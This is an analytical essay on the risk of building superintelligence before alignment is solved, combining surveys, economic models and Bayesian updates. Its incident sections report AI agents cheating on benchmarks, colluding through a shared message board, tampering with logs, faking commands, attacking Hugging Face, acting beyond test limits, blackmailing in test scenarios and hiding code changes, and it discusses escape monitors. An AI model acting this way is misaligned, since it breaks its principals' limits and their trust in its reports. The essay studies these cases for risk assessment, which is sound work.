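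The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks political will and serious investment in safety could lower the risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer. This would be well below the break-even risk of 40% in the example where the world does fairly well without superintelligence. But a world that took the problem this seriously would probably also solve more of the alignment problem before launch, so we can infer little from the 7% figure about the risk if a company launched with today's methods.

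Carlsmith's idea of handling the problem is a more modest form of caution. A company that could not trust its superintelligence with a power grid might still use it to prove theorems. Competitors could then gain an advantage by allowing theirs to do more. Großmann's point about scale also applies, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion. Imperfect methods can be enough only if people can recover from every one of those failures.

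### Letting weaker AIs finish the research

Leike thinks people need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. Such an AI would be much less capable than a superintelligence and would do research in their own field, so alignment researchers could still read and check its work. He argues that if humans could eventually have solved the problem, an AI with the same ability could too. OpenAI has a similar plan. Pachocki says the company intends to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment.

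Two experiments in 2026 tested parts of this idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a small-scale version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor. A weak model taught a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. The AIs reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

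The AIs' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method made coding performance worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system. The AIs also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.

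Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten known faults out of small models, including deception, flattery and making things up. The teams proposed methods, tested them, shared the results and tried again for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the teams had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

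For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the AIs, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the AIs' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Starting from a human idea did not help the AIs. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of AI runs in which they found cheating.

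These results show that AIs can do useful alignment research when there is a reliable way to score it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about the work that nobody knows how to score. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. Somebody has to judge what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one, and how much confidence a large collection of such tests justifies. Developers cannot check these judgments by launching a dangerous system to see what happens.

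Human judges make systematic mistakes on questions like these. An AI trained to win their approval will learn to produce work that looks right to them, so its remaining errors will tend to be ones they miss. This can happen even if the AI has no hidden aims. The AI may also make mistakes that no human would, such as choosing a file name that lets the model being tested recognize the test.

Copies of the same AI are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all miss the flaw when that assumption is false, the chance is just over 10%. A company that treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about a hundred.

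Leike acknowledges part of this problem, saying that Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on tasks that are hard to judge and made little progress. He hopes to get around this by making more of the research measurable, and by having AIs try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. That should help with finding methods, but it helps less with the final judgement of whether a method is safe to rely on. Bowkis and colleagues think AIs might learn to make such judgements from easier tasks, or people might break the judgements into parts they can check. Neither approach is ready yet.

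If AIs do the alignment research, it also has to keep pace with capability research, because the same AIs can work on both. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, which probably gives capability research the advantage. Leike warns that progress may become so fast that it leaves little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Developers would therefore need to be willing to hold back a finished system, as in Bostrom's proposal for a pause after the system exists.

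If the plan works, AIs do most of the work of solving alignment, and the solution comes late but still before a superintelligence goes into operation. The disagreement with MIRI is about how to reach that solution, since the plan requires companies to keep building more capable AIs while the problem is unsolved.

### Getting the benefits from other systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people can have nearly everything they want from AI without superintelligence. He thinks the danger comes from combining very high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that a system lacking at least one of these can remain a tool. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, was extremely capable but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the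 language model GPT-4. Aguirre would also combine several limited systems into one whose parts people could understand, and would have governments cap the computing power used to train and run AI.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, proposed a different kind of limit: a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer was. Such a system could speed up research and estimate how likely an action proposed by another AI was to do harm.

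In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says he wants to build separate systems with limited autonomy for particular fields. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most. He expects this approach to deliver almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks.

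Carlsmith's longer list of alternatives includes AIs that think fast but are only somewhat better than humans, agents that care only about the short term, and humans with enhanced minds. He expects some of these to be slower or more expensive. But if progress on a disease depends mainly on how long clinical trials take, a superintelligence might not cure it much sooner than a fast AI that is only somewhat better than humans.

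Aguirre concedes that waiting would delay cures, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks waiting is better anyway, because superintelligence would still be available later and almost everyone would benefit from it. But the longer the wait, the more people would die before they could benefit.

It may also be hard to keep the systems limited. Aguirre notes that pushing one of his three properties very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. For example, someone could ask a question-answering system what to do next, carry out the answer and ask again. He suggests training such systems to avoid questions about what to do, but this would make them less useful to the people who are tempted by agents. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to develop faster,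 and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to contain and align a system that keeps getting smarter.

Despite the name, a set of specialist systems like Suleyman's would not be a superintelligence, because each would be far better than people in only one field. Most versions of this route therefore do not contradict MIRI's claim. The exception would be a system that never acted but could answer almost any question far better than people can. That would be a superintelligence, and it might be safe and useful even if nobody knew how to align a superintelligent agent.

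In the three-outcome calculation, better narrow systems raise the baseline, S. If success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, raising S from 60 to 90 would lower the break-even risk from 40% to 10%. The more of the benefits people can get from narrow systems, the weaker the case for building superintelligence before it is safe.

### A misaligned superintelligence that spares people

Finally, people might do well even if alignment fails completely. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) imagines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it. If humans can and would punish theft severely enough, the AI does better by buying the zinc.

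Thompson then considers weaker humans, who cannot punish the AI. If they can move to a rival AI's territory, robbing them too heavily drives them away. If there is only one AI and they cannot escape, it still gains from their future work. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year, and will continue as long as the AI takes no more than half. Taking half brings the AI 50 every year, while taking everything brings it 100 once. An AI that looks more than two years ahead will leave them something to live on. Even if the AI has no lasting interest in them, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

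Bensinger and colleagues' objection to relying on trade applies here too. If a far-sighted AI could produce 200 a year by itself using the land and energy that people need, it would have more reason to take everything.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when trade stops protecting people. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People need a certain share to keep supplying labour and infrastructure, and a certain share to be as well off as they were before AI. Let h be the larger of these. If people stop supplying the AI, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full level, so θ measures how independent it is. An AI that doesn't care about people can make a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

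θ < 1 − h

If people need 20% of the resources, the AI can use the other 80% at full productivity. If its independence, meaning the share of its productivity it would keep without people, is above 80%, it does better alone with all the resources. Its capability doesn't affect this threshold, because greater capability multiplies its output equally in both cases.

People might also protect themselves by being able to do damage. If the AI is fully independent, they can keep their old standard of living only if the fraction of its potential output they could destroy is larger than the fraction of resources they need. As the AI grows more productive, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of its potential output. An early deal would not solve this, because the AI cannot credibly promise to keep it after becoming stronger.

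Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that human leverage will fade as AI becomes more capable. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, the AI may go on needing people. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who support trade with AIs, want them to have the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides gain from keeping the peace. But as Mohseni notes, they set aside the most capable AIs, which might not need anything from humans.

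Another hope is that an AI would spare people because doing so would take so few resources. Mohseni's model can represent this too. If technology makes resources s times as productive when people use them, people need only 1/s of the resources to regain their old standard of living. If s is 1,000, they need 0.1%. Even an AI that cared about people only slightly might seem likely to leave them that much.

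The cost is small compared with everything the AI owns, but what matters to the AI is whether it would rather use that 0.1% for something else. Let κ be its output per unit of resources, and α the weight it gives to human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal. Suppose it no longer needs people and can dictate the terms. In the model, human welfare rises with resources but levels off, and at the old standard of living a small extra amount of resources adds welfare at a rate of s/e, where e is about 2.72. The same resources are worth κ to the AI's own goal. People therefore end up above their old standard of living only if α × s/e is greater than (1 − α) × κ, which rearranges to

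α > eκ / (eκ + s)

If κ is 1 and s is 10, the AI has to give human welfare a weight of at least 21%. This minimum rises to 96% if κ is 100 and s is still 10, but falls back to 21% if s also rises to 1,000. The percentages depend on the units used to measure the two kinds of value, but the pattern doesn't. The AI has to be almost perfectly aligned only if resources keep becoming more valuable to it relative to what people could gain from them, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. An AI whose use for resources levelled off could spare people while caring much less about them.

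An AI that cares slightly about humans might not continue to. Mohseni also considers a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. The caring AIs last only if something reliably penalizes the ones that keep more. He cites Barnett's opposing argument from 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This is plausible for an AI that would attack only out of fear, but less plausible for one that wants the land humans occupy.

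Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as before AI, which is a higher standard than survival. An unaligned AI might let a few million people live in a reserve. That would be far better for them than death, but it could still be an existential catastrophe, setting aside any value in the AI's own future. In the calculation, the reserve would raise B, the value of a catastrophe. If success is worth 100 and the baseline is worth 60, raising B from 0 to 10 moves the break-even risk only from 40% to about 44%. An unaligned AI would have to leave people enough to flourish to contradict the claim that good outcomes require alignment.

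### Combining the chances

Even if each route to a good outcome without first solving alignment is unlikely, their combined chance can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary training has a 10% chance of producing good values. If it fails, imperfect methods and caution have a 30% chance of preventing disaster, and if those fail too, the AI has a 10% chance of treating people well anyway. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 57%.

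The later figures should assume that the earlier safeguards have failed. If training has produced an AI with bad values, correcting it is probably harder than the inventors of the correction methods expected. If the AI has also defeated those methods, it has probably gained a lot of power over people. Lowering the later figures from 30% and 10% to 10% and 2% gives a risk of about 79%.

Both risk estimates are too low to support the claim that nothing good could come of building superintelligence now. They are far above the 40% break-even risk for a world that would do fairly well without superintelligence, but below the 90% break-even risk for a world with poor prospects. Useful narrow systems, and weaker AIs that can help with alignment research, would make that first case more likely, provided that people used the delay to finish the research.

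## How likely disaster is: surveys and the record of current models

The chances in that example are invented. Evidence about p comes from people's estimates and from the behaviour of existing AI systems. Neither measures p directly, because nobody has launched a superintelligence. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People in the field nevertheless quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization, so two people who quote the same number may disagree about how likely extinction is.

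### What people answer

The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 people answered it. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Wording made little difference to the median, which was 5% on three of the four versions of the question and 10% on the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

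The expected value of building falls linearly as the probability of disaster rises, so someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean estimate rather than the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 80%, the median is 5% but the mean is 12.5%. But a few extreme answers can then determine the result, and nobody knows whether the people who gave them are the best or the worst informed.

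Later surveys of researchers have asked different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that was sent to 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Most respondents (87%) thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

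We can infer little about p from these answers. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 5%, but anyone deciding whether to build still needs a range of values, since they act on one whether or not they state it.

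*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives probabilities from 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, only five risks were above 10%. But "catastrophic" can mean a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or $100 billion in losses. Most such events would leave humanity's long-term future intact, so the figures cannot be used as estimates of p. They are better evidence that the experts think precautions matter a great deal.

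In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Respondents could favour this without thinking disaster is likely. If success is worth 100, the baseline 97 and catastrophe 0, building has a lower expected value than the baseline whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 3%.

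Forecasters disagree too. Kauk notes that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, differ from specialists by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who forecast how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's population. Many of the panel's questions specify how fast AI progresses. Forecasts of this kind are closer to what the calculation requires, but they are conditional on the speed of progress rather than on whether anyone has solved alignment.

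Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on what is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question nearly identical to the 2023 one. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to attend an event about it.

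The same caution applies to the researchers who made headlines in September 2026. Common Dreams reported that Hubinger called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. They know the systems well, but many people who work on AI safety chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious.

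Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are not independent, because the models learned from much the same text, including reports of the human surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' answers therefore give no reason to change p to someone who has already taken the human answers into account.

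### From the overall risk to the risk of an unsolved launch

Most of these estimates are of the overall risk from AI, averaged over futures in which people solve alignment before launch, launch without solving it, or never build a superintelligence. To decide whether to build before alignment is solved, we need the risk given that it is still unsolved at launch, which we call p in this section.

Let r be the overall risk and u the probability that people launch a superintelligence with alignment unsolved. Let s be the average risk in all the other futures. Then

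r = u × p + (1 − u) × s

which rearranges to

p = (r − (1 − u) × s) / u

Suppose the overall risk of disaster is 10%, the chance of an unsolved launch is 20%, and there is no risk without one. Then p, the risk given an unsolved launch, is 10% / 20%, or 50%. If futures without such a launch carry a 5% risk, for example because people misuse an obedient AI, they account for 4 of the 10 percentage points (80% × 5%), and p falls to 6% / 20%, or 30%.

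The table shows p for several overall risks, assuming again that the other futures are safe.

| Overall risk | p if an unsolved launch has a 20% chance | p if it has a 50% chance | p if it has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median in 2023) | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| 16.2% (mean in 2023) | 81% | 32% | 20% |

A low overall estimate of disaster is therefore weak evidence that launching early would be safe. Someone who says 10% may think that launching before alignment is solved would carry a 50% chance of disaster, but trust governments and companies to prevent such a launch. Someone else may say 10% because they expect the launch to happen and think it would probably go well. If the break-even risk is 40%, only the first person should oppose building now, though both gave the same survey answer.

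Changes in the overall figure are also ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. If AI is advancing faster than people expected, there is less time to solve alignment, and u goes up. With p fixed at 50%, a rise in u from 20% to 40% would double the overall risk from 10% to 20%, even though a launch would be no more dangerous.

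So the researchers' answers are compatible with a p of 6% or of 81%, depending on how likely they thought it was that superintelligence would be launched before alignment was solved. The survey did not include that question. The answers give someone without strong views a reason to avoid values of p near 0% or 100%, but not much more.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The behaviour of current models is more direct evidence of what an unaligned system would do. One way to judge how far a finding should move p is to estimate K, the number of times more likely the finding would be if an unsolved launch would end in catastrophe than if it would not. By Bayes' rule, the finding multiplies the odds of catastrophe by K. A K of 2 raises p from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, and from 90% to 95%, while a K of 1 leaves it unchanged. The values of K below are rough judgements, and readers can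 substitute their own.

The most detailed evidence comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

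OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To pass a task, an agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and they noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. One agent used the repository to set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it.

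The agents soon worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer. Many then worked together on ways to fool the scorer, such as replacing the target program or tampering with the logs. Some ran experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. A single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods.

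The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though only on a small scale. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

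The incident supports part of the argument that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with ours, because the agents knowingly went outside their task to pass it. The incident also weakens the hope that other AIs would stop one that misbehaved. More than half of the agents that used the board took part in the attack, and METR found hundreds cooperating when each was supposed to work alone.

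On the other hand, the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and they showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. They also stated their plans in words that investigators could read. Even people who think alignment will be fairly easy would expect some cheating from a system under heavy pressure to score well, though perhaps not on this scale. A K of about 1.5 seems reasonable, which raises p from 10% to 14%, or from 50% to 60%.

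One of the investigators gives the attack more weight, calling it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If more capable agents would be better at hiding such an operation, a year without another detected attack would be less reassuring than it seems.

### Other incidents and tests

METR had already documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some of the evidence on Anthropic's models includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

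Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate for this test could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

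That is far too often for a system that people hope to trust with more power. But a hacking test with the safeguards off is close to the worst case, and the fault resembles the one METR found at OpenAI, so someone who has already raised p because of the Hugging Face attack should raise it only a little further, with a K of perhaps 1.2.

Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests by a single partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes its instructions and attacks what it takes for a practice target shows poor judgement at most. This is little evidence about whether the model's goals conflict with ours, so a K of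 1.1 is enough.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The rate of four in 481 million probably understates how often the models do such harm when they can, because most of the transcripts gave them no chance to. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident, so this one may have missed others. The result makes it less likely that current models cause serious damage whenever they can, so it should lower p slightly. A K of 0.9 would lower p from 50% to 47%.

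In earlier tests, researchers found that leading models would take harmful actions in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. According to a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the company has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests, which fits Leike's report that later models behaved better. But the same post describes new failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, or coached a person who was acting for them.

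Both readings of this history are reasonable. Developers can reduce a fault once they know about it, which we wouldn't expect if training gave them very little control over a model's goals. But known tests are the easiest to improve on, and people have found other faults after each round of fixes. The improvement deserves a K of about 0.8, which lowers p from 50% to 44%. K should be lower if models did as well on faults that their developers had never looked for.

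Anthropic has also tightened its controls. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for attempts by models to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. A check of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's standard enclosure, although models had exploited some mistakes in how staff had set it up. These measures lower the risk from today's models, but they should hardly change p, because a superintelligence would be much better at getting around them.

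### How far the record carries over to superintelligence

Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in current models as low. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says that it had previously rated the risk "very low" and that the recent incidents had made it less certain. This change is no further reason to raise p, since it rests on the same incidents.

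The low rating itself is also weak evidence about p. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from the models' limits, claiming they are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use in secret. A superintelligence would almost certainly have such abilities. The report also relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, but it acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it grows. Hubinger can therefore call the present risk low and still put the probability of extinction within a decade above 10% without contradicting himself.

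METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens reassuring results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has hardly estimated how much this suspicion changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2.

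A simple calculation shows how much the gap matters. Suppose someone starts with a p of 50%, and a future model passes every test its developers can devise. If good behaviour carried over fully to superintelligence, the results would lower p to 10%. If it did not carry over at all, they would leave p at 50%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that it carries over should then put p at

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%

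Even a perfect record would lower the estimated danger by less than a third. To bring p down to 20%, the person would have to be 75% confident that the behaviour carries over. Research on *why* a model behaves well can raise that confidence, so it may be more useful than another set of good scores.

Bad behaviour in current models is also an imperfect guide to how later systems will behave. Developers saw the Hugging Face attack and can train against its causes, so a later system may not share them. However, a misaligned AI may behave well until it can win, whereas a well-meaning AI has no similar reason to behave badly while it is weak. Bad behaviour in a weak model is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than good behaviour.

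The values of K given above already allow for this, and for some of the overlap between incidents. Multiplying them gives 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 1.4, so the record of 2026 should raise p from 10% to about 14%, from 50% to 59%, or from 90% to 93%. Two people who began at 10% and 90% would still be 79 percentage points apart. The record makes a practical difference mainly to someone who was already close to the break-even risk. If that risk is 40%, a person who began the year with a p of 35% would now be at about 43%, and so would have moved from below the break-even risk to above it.

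## What good and bad outcomes would be worth

That 40% comes from invented values of 100 for success, 60 for the baseline and 0 for catastrophe. People disagree about these values as well as about the risk. Some expect a misaligned AI to leave the universe empty, others think the AI's own future might be worth about as much as ours, and a few worry about an outcome much worse than an empty universe. It is also unclear how good a future people would make with an aligned superintelligence.

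### Seven kinds of future

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares sorted possible futures into seven bins and measured them against the best that anyone could make of the reachable universe. The reachable universe is the part our descendants could settle before reaching the limits set by cosmic expansion or meeting an advanced alien civilization. The last column of the table converts into percentages his odds for a scenario in which people never build superintelligence and nobody else ever takes over from them.

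| Bin | What the future is like | Chance if humans stay in control without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | Achieves at least 95% of its potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilizations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Worse than a weak utopia, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
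| Conscious meh | Worse than pretty good, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Under 0.5% |

Soares called his numbers rough and unstable. He put the chance of a strong utopia at about 100% if people aimed a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. For a misaligned superintelligence, he gave about a 90% chance of a future with little or no conscious experience and about a 10% chance of something better than nothing. He put the chance of a strong dystopia below 0.5% in every scenario.

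He thought humans without superintelligence had an 80% chance of eventually being overrun by aliens or an alien-built AI. If we count only the strong utopias, humans who kept control would achieve about 13% of the potential value on average (14% × 95%), and the risk from aliens cuts this to less than 3%. But this is the value of *never* building superintelligence. The baseline S, the value of not building it *now*, can be much higher because people could still build it later.

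The bins rank futures but don't measure how much better one is than another. A weak utopia might achieve 90% of the potential value or less than 1%, so two people could accept all of Soares's odds and still disagree widely about S. His odds do put B near zero. Even if every future in the better 10% were as good as success, B would be only 10 on a scale where G is 100. Like the reserve for surviving humans, this would hardly change the break-even risk.

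### Why a misaligned AI might leave nothing of value

Soares thinks the best future would probably look unrecognizably alien to us, and he hopes people will one day befriend silicon minds. The worry in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* is that AIs would make the future "bleak and desolate" by any standard, not that it wouldn't be human. In its parable, friendly humans meet an alien horde that would like few things more than to murder them and lay eggs in their corpses. The humans' delight in other kinds of minds is one of their own values, and the aliens don't share it.

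Soares's forecast of emptiness depends heavily on his view that a superintelligence, like Deep Blue, could succeed without being conscious. His 2022 essay illustrates this with an imaginary time machine that produces a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips and, if it hasn't, resets time and tries again. The machine doesn't think or feel. Yet in the one history it keeps, events would unfold as though a brilliant planner were getting around every obstacle to making paperclips. The example is less informative about the AIs people can actually build, which can't try every possible history and have to think instead.

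He thinks human consciousness is an accident of how our brains evolved, and that AI training is unlikely to repeat it. He was about 90% confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He concedes that misaligned AI would lead to good outcomes more often if consciousness were a very common accident.

Soares also expected a random alien species to make a better future than a misaligned AI. Evolution selects creatures for leaving descendants over many generations. In humans, who lived in groups larger than a family, this happened to produce concern for strangers. AI developers select for whatever makes a system capable soonest, which he thought much less likely to produce anything we would value. This comparison leaves out that language models learn from human writing, so at least their concepts come from evolved creatures.

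### Whether the AI's own welfare would count

Other people think an unaligned AI might do something worthwhile with the universe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered when this would be true and warned against assuming it. He wrote that people who feel they should be happy for their AI descendants are comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through space, doing an AI's equivalent of maximizing profit.

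Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, was more sympathetic to unaligned AIs in a 2024 essay. He considered total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total welfare, no matter whose it is. Some utilitarians measure welfare by conscious happiness and others by how far beings get what they want. Either way, alignment mainly changes whose wishes come true. If AIs replaced people, an AI civilization would remain, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization.

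Alignment might still matter to a total utilitarian if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones, but Barnett doubted that they would be. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose at least twice, it may not be rare. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which an AI could do too. An AI with a pointless goal could enjoy achieving it, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch.

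The octopus example will not persuade someone who thinks, as Soares does, that planning and feeling are separate abilities, because consciousness could have evolved many times in animals and still be unnecessary for a machine that plans. Barnett's case is stronger if AIs have to cope with the same kind of physical world that animals do, since similar pressures might produce similar minds.

Alignment might also matter because aligned AIs would share a human wish to create more happy beings. Barnett thought this wish was weak, since few people are total utilitarians and people who deliberately breed conscious creatures most often do so for food. Many people would also rather protect a forest than replace it with a data centre full of happy digital minds, so an AI with no attachment to forests might create more welfare. Barnett concluded that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment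 was very uncertain and plausibly about neutral.

Barnett still supported alignment work because it would benefit people who are alive today. He also described "human species preservationism", which values the survival of the species over and above the lives of its members. Someone who holds this view might delay a cure for ageing by a century, at the cost of billions of lives, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejected the view as speciesist, but for people who hold it, B is very low however happy the AIs are.

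### By-products and deliberate good

Barnett compared how people and AIs would use their resources in ordinary production and consumption. Ryan Greenblatt replied that he expected nearly all of the value to come instead from beings deliberately trying to create good lives. He argued that a mind designed to have a wonderful life could produce far more welfare from the same computing power than a mind designed to do a job.

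Suppose that 10% of resources belong to people who want to do as much good as possible, and that they get 100 units of value from resources that would yield 1 unit in ordinary use. The total value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9, and the altruists produce 92% of it. Greenblatt thought they might acquire most of the computing power. People who mainly want status might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and sell their computing power cheaply.

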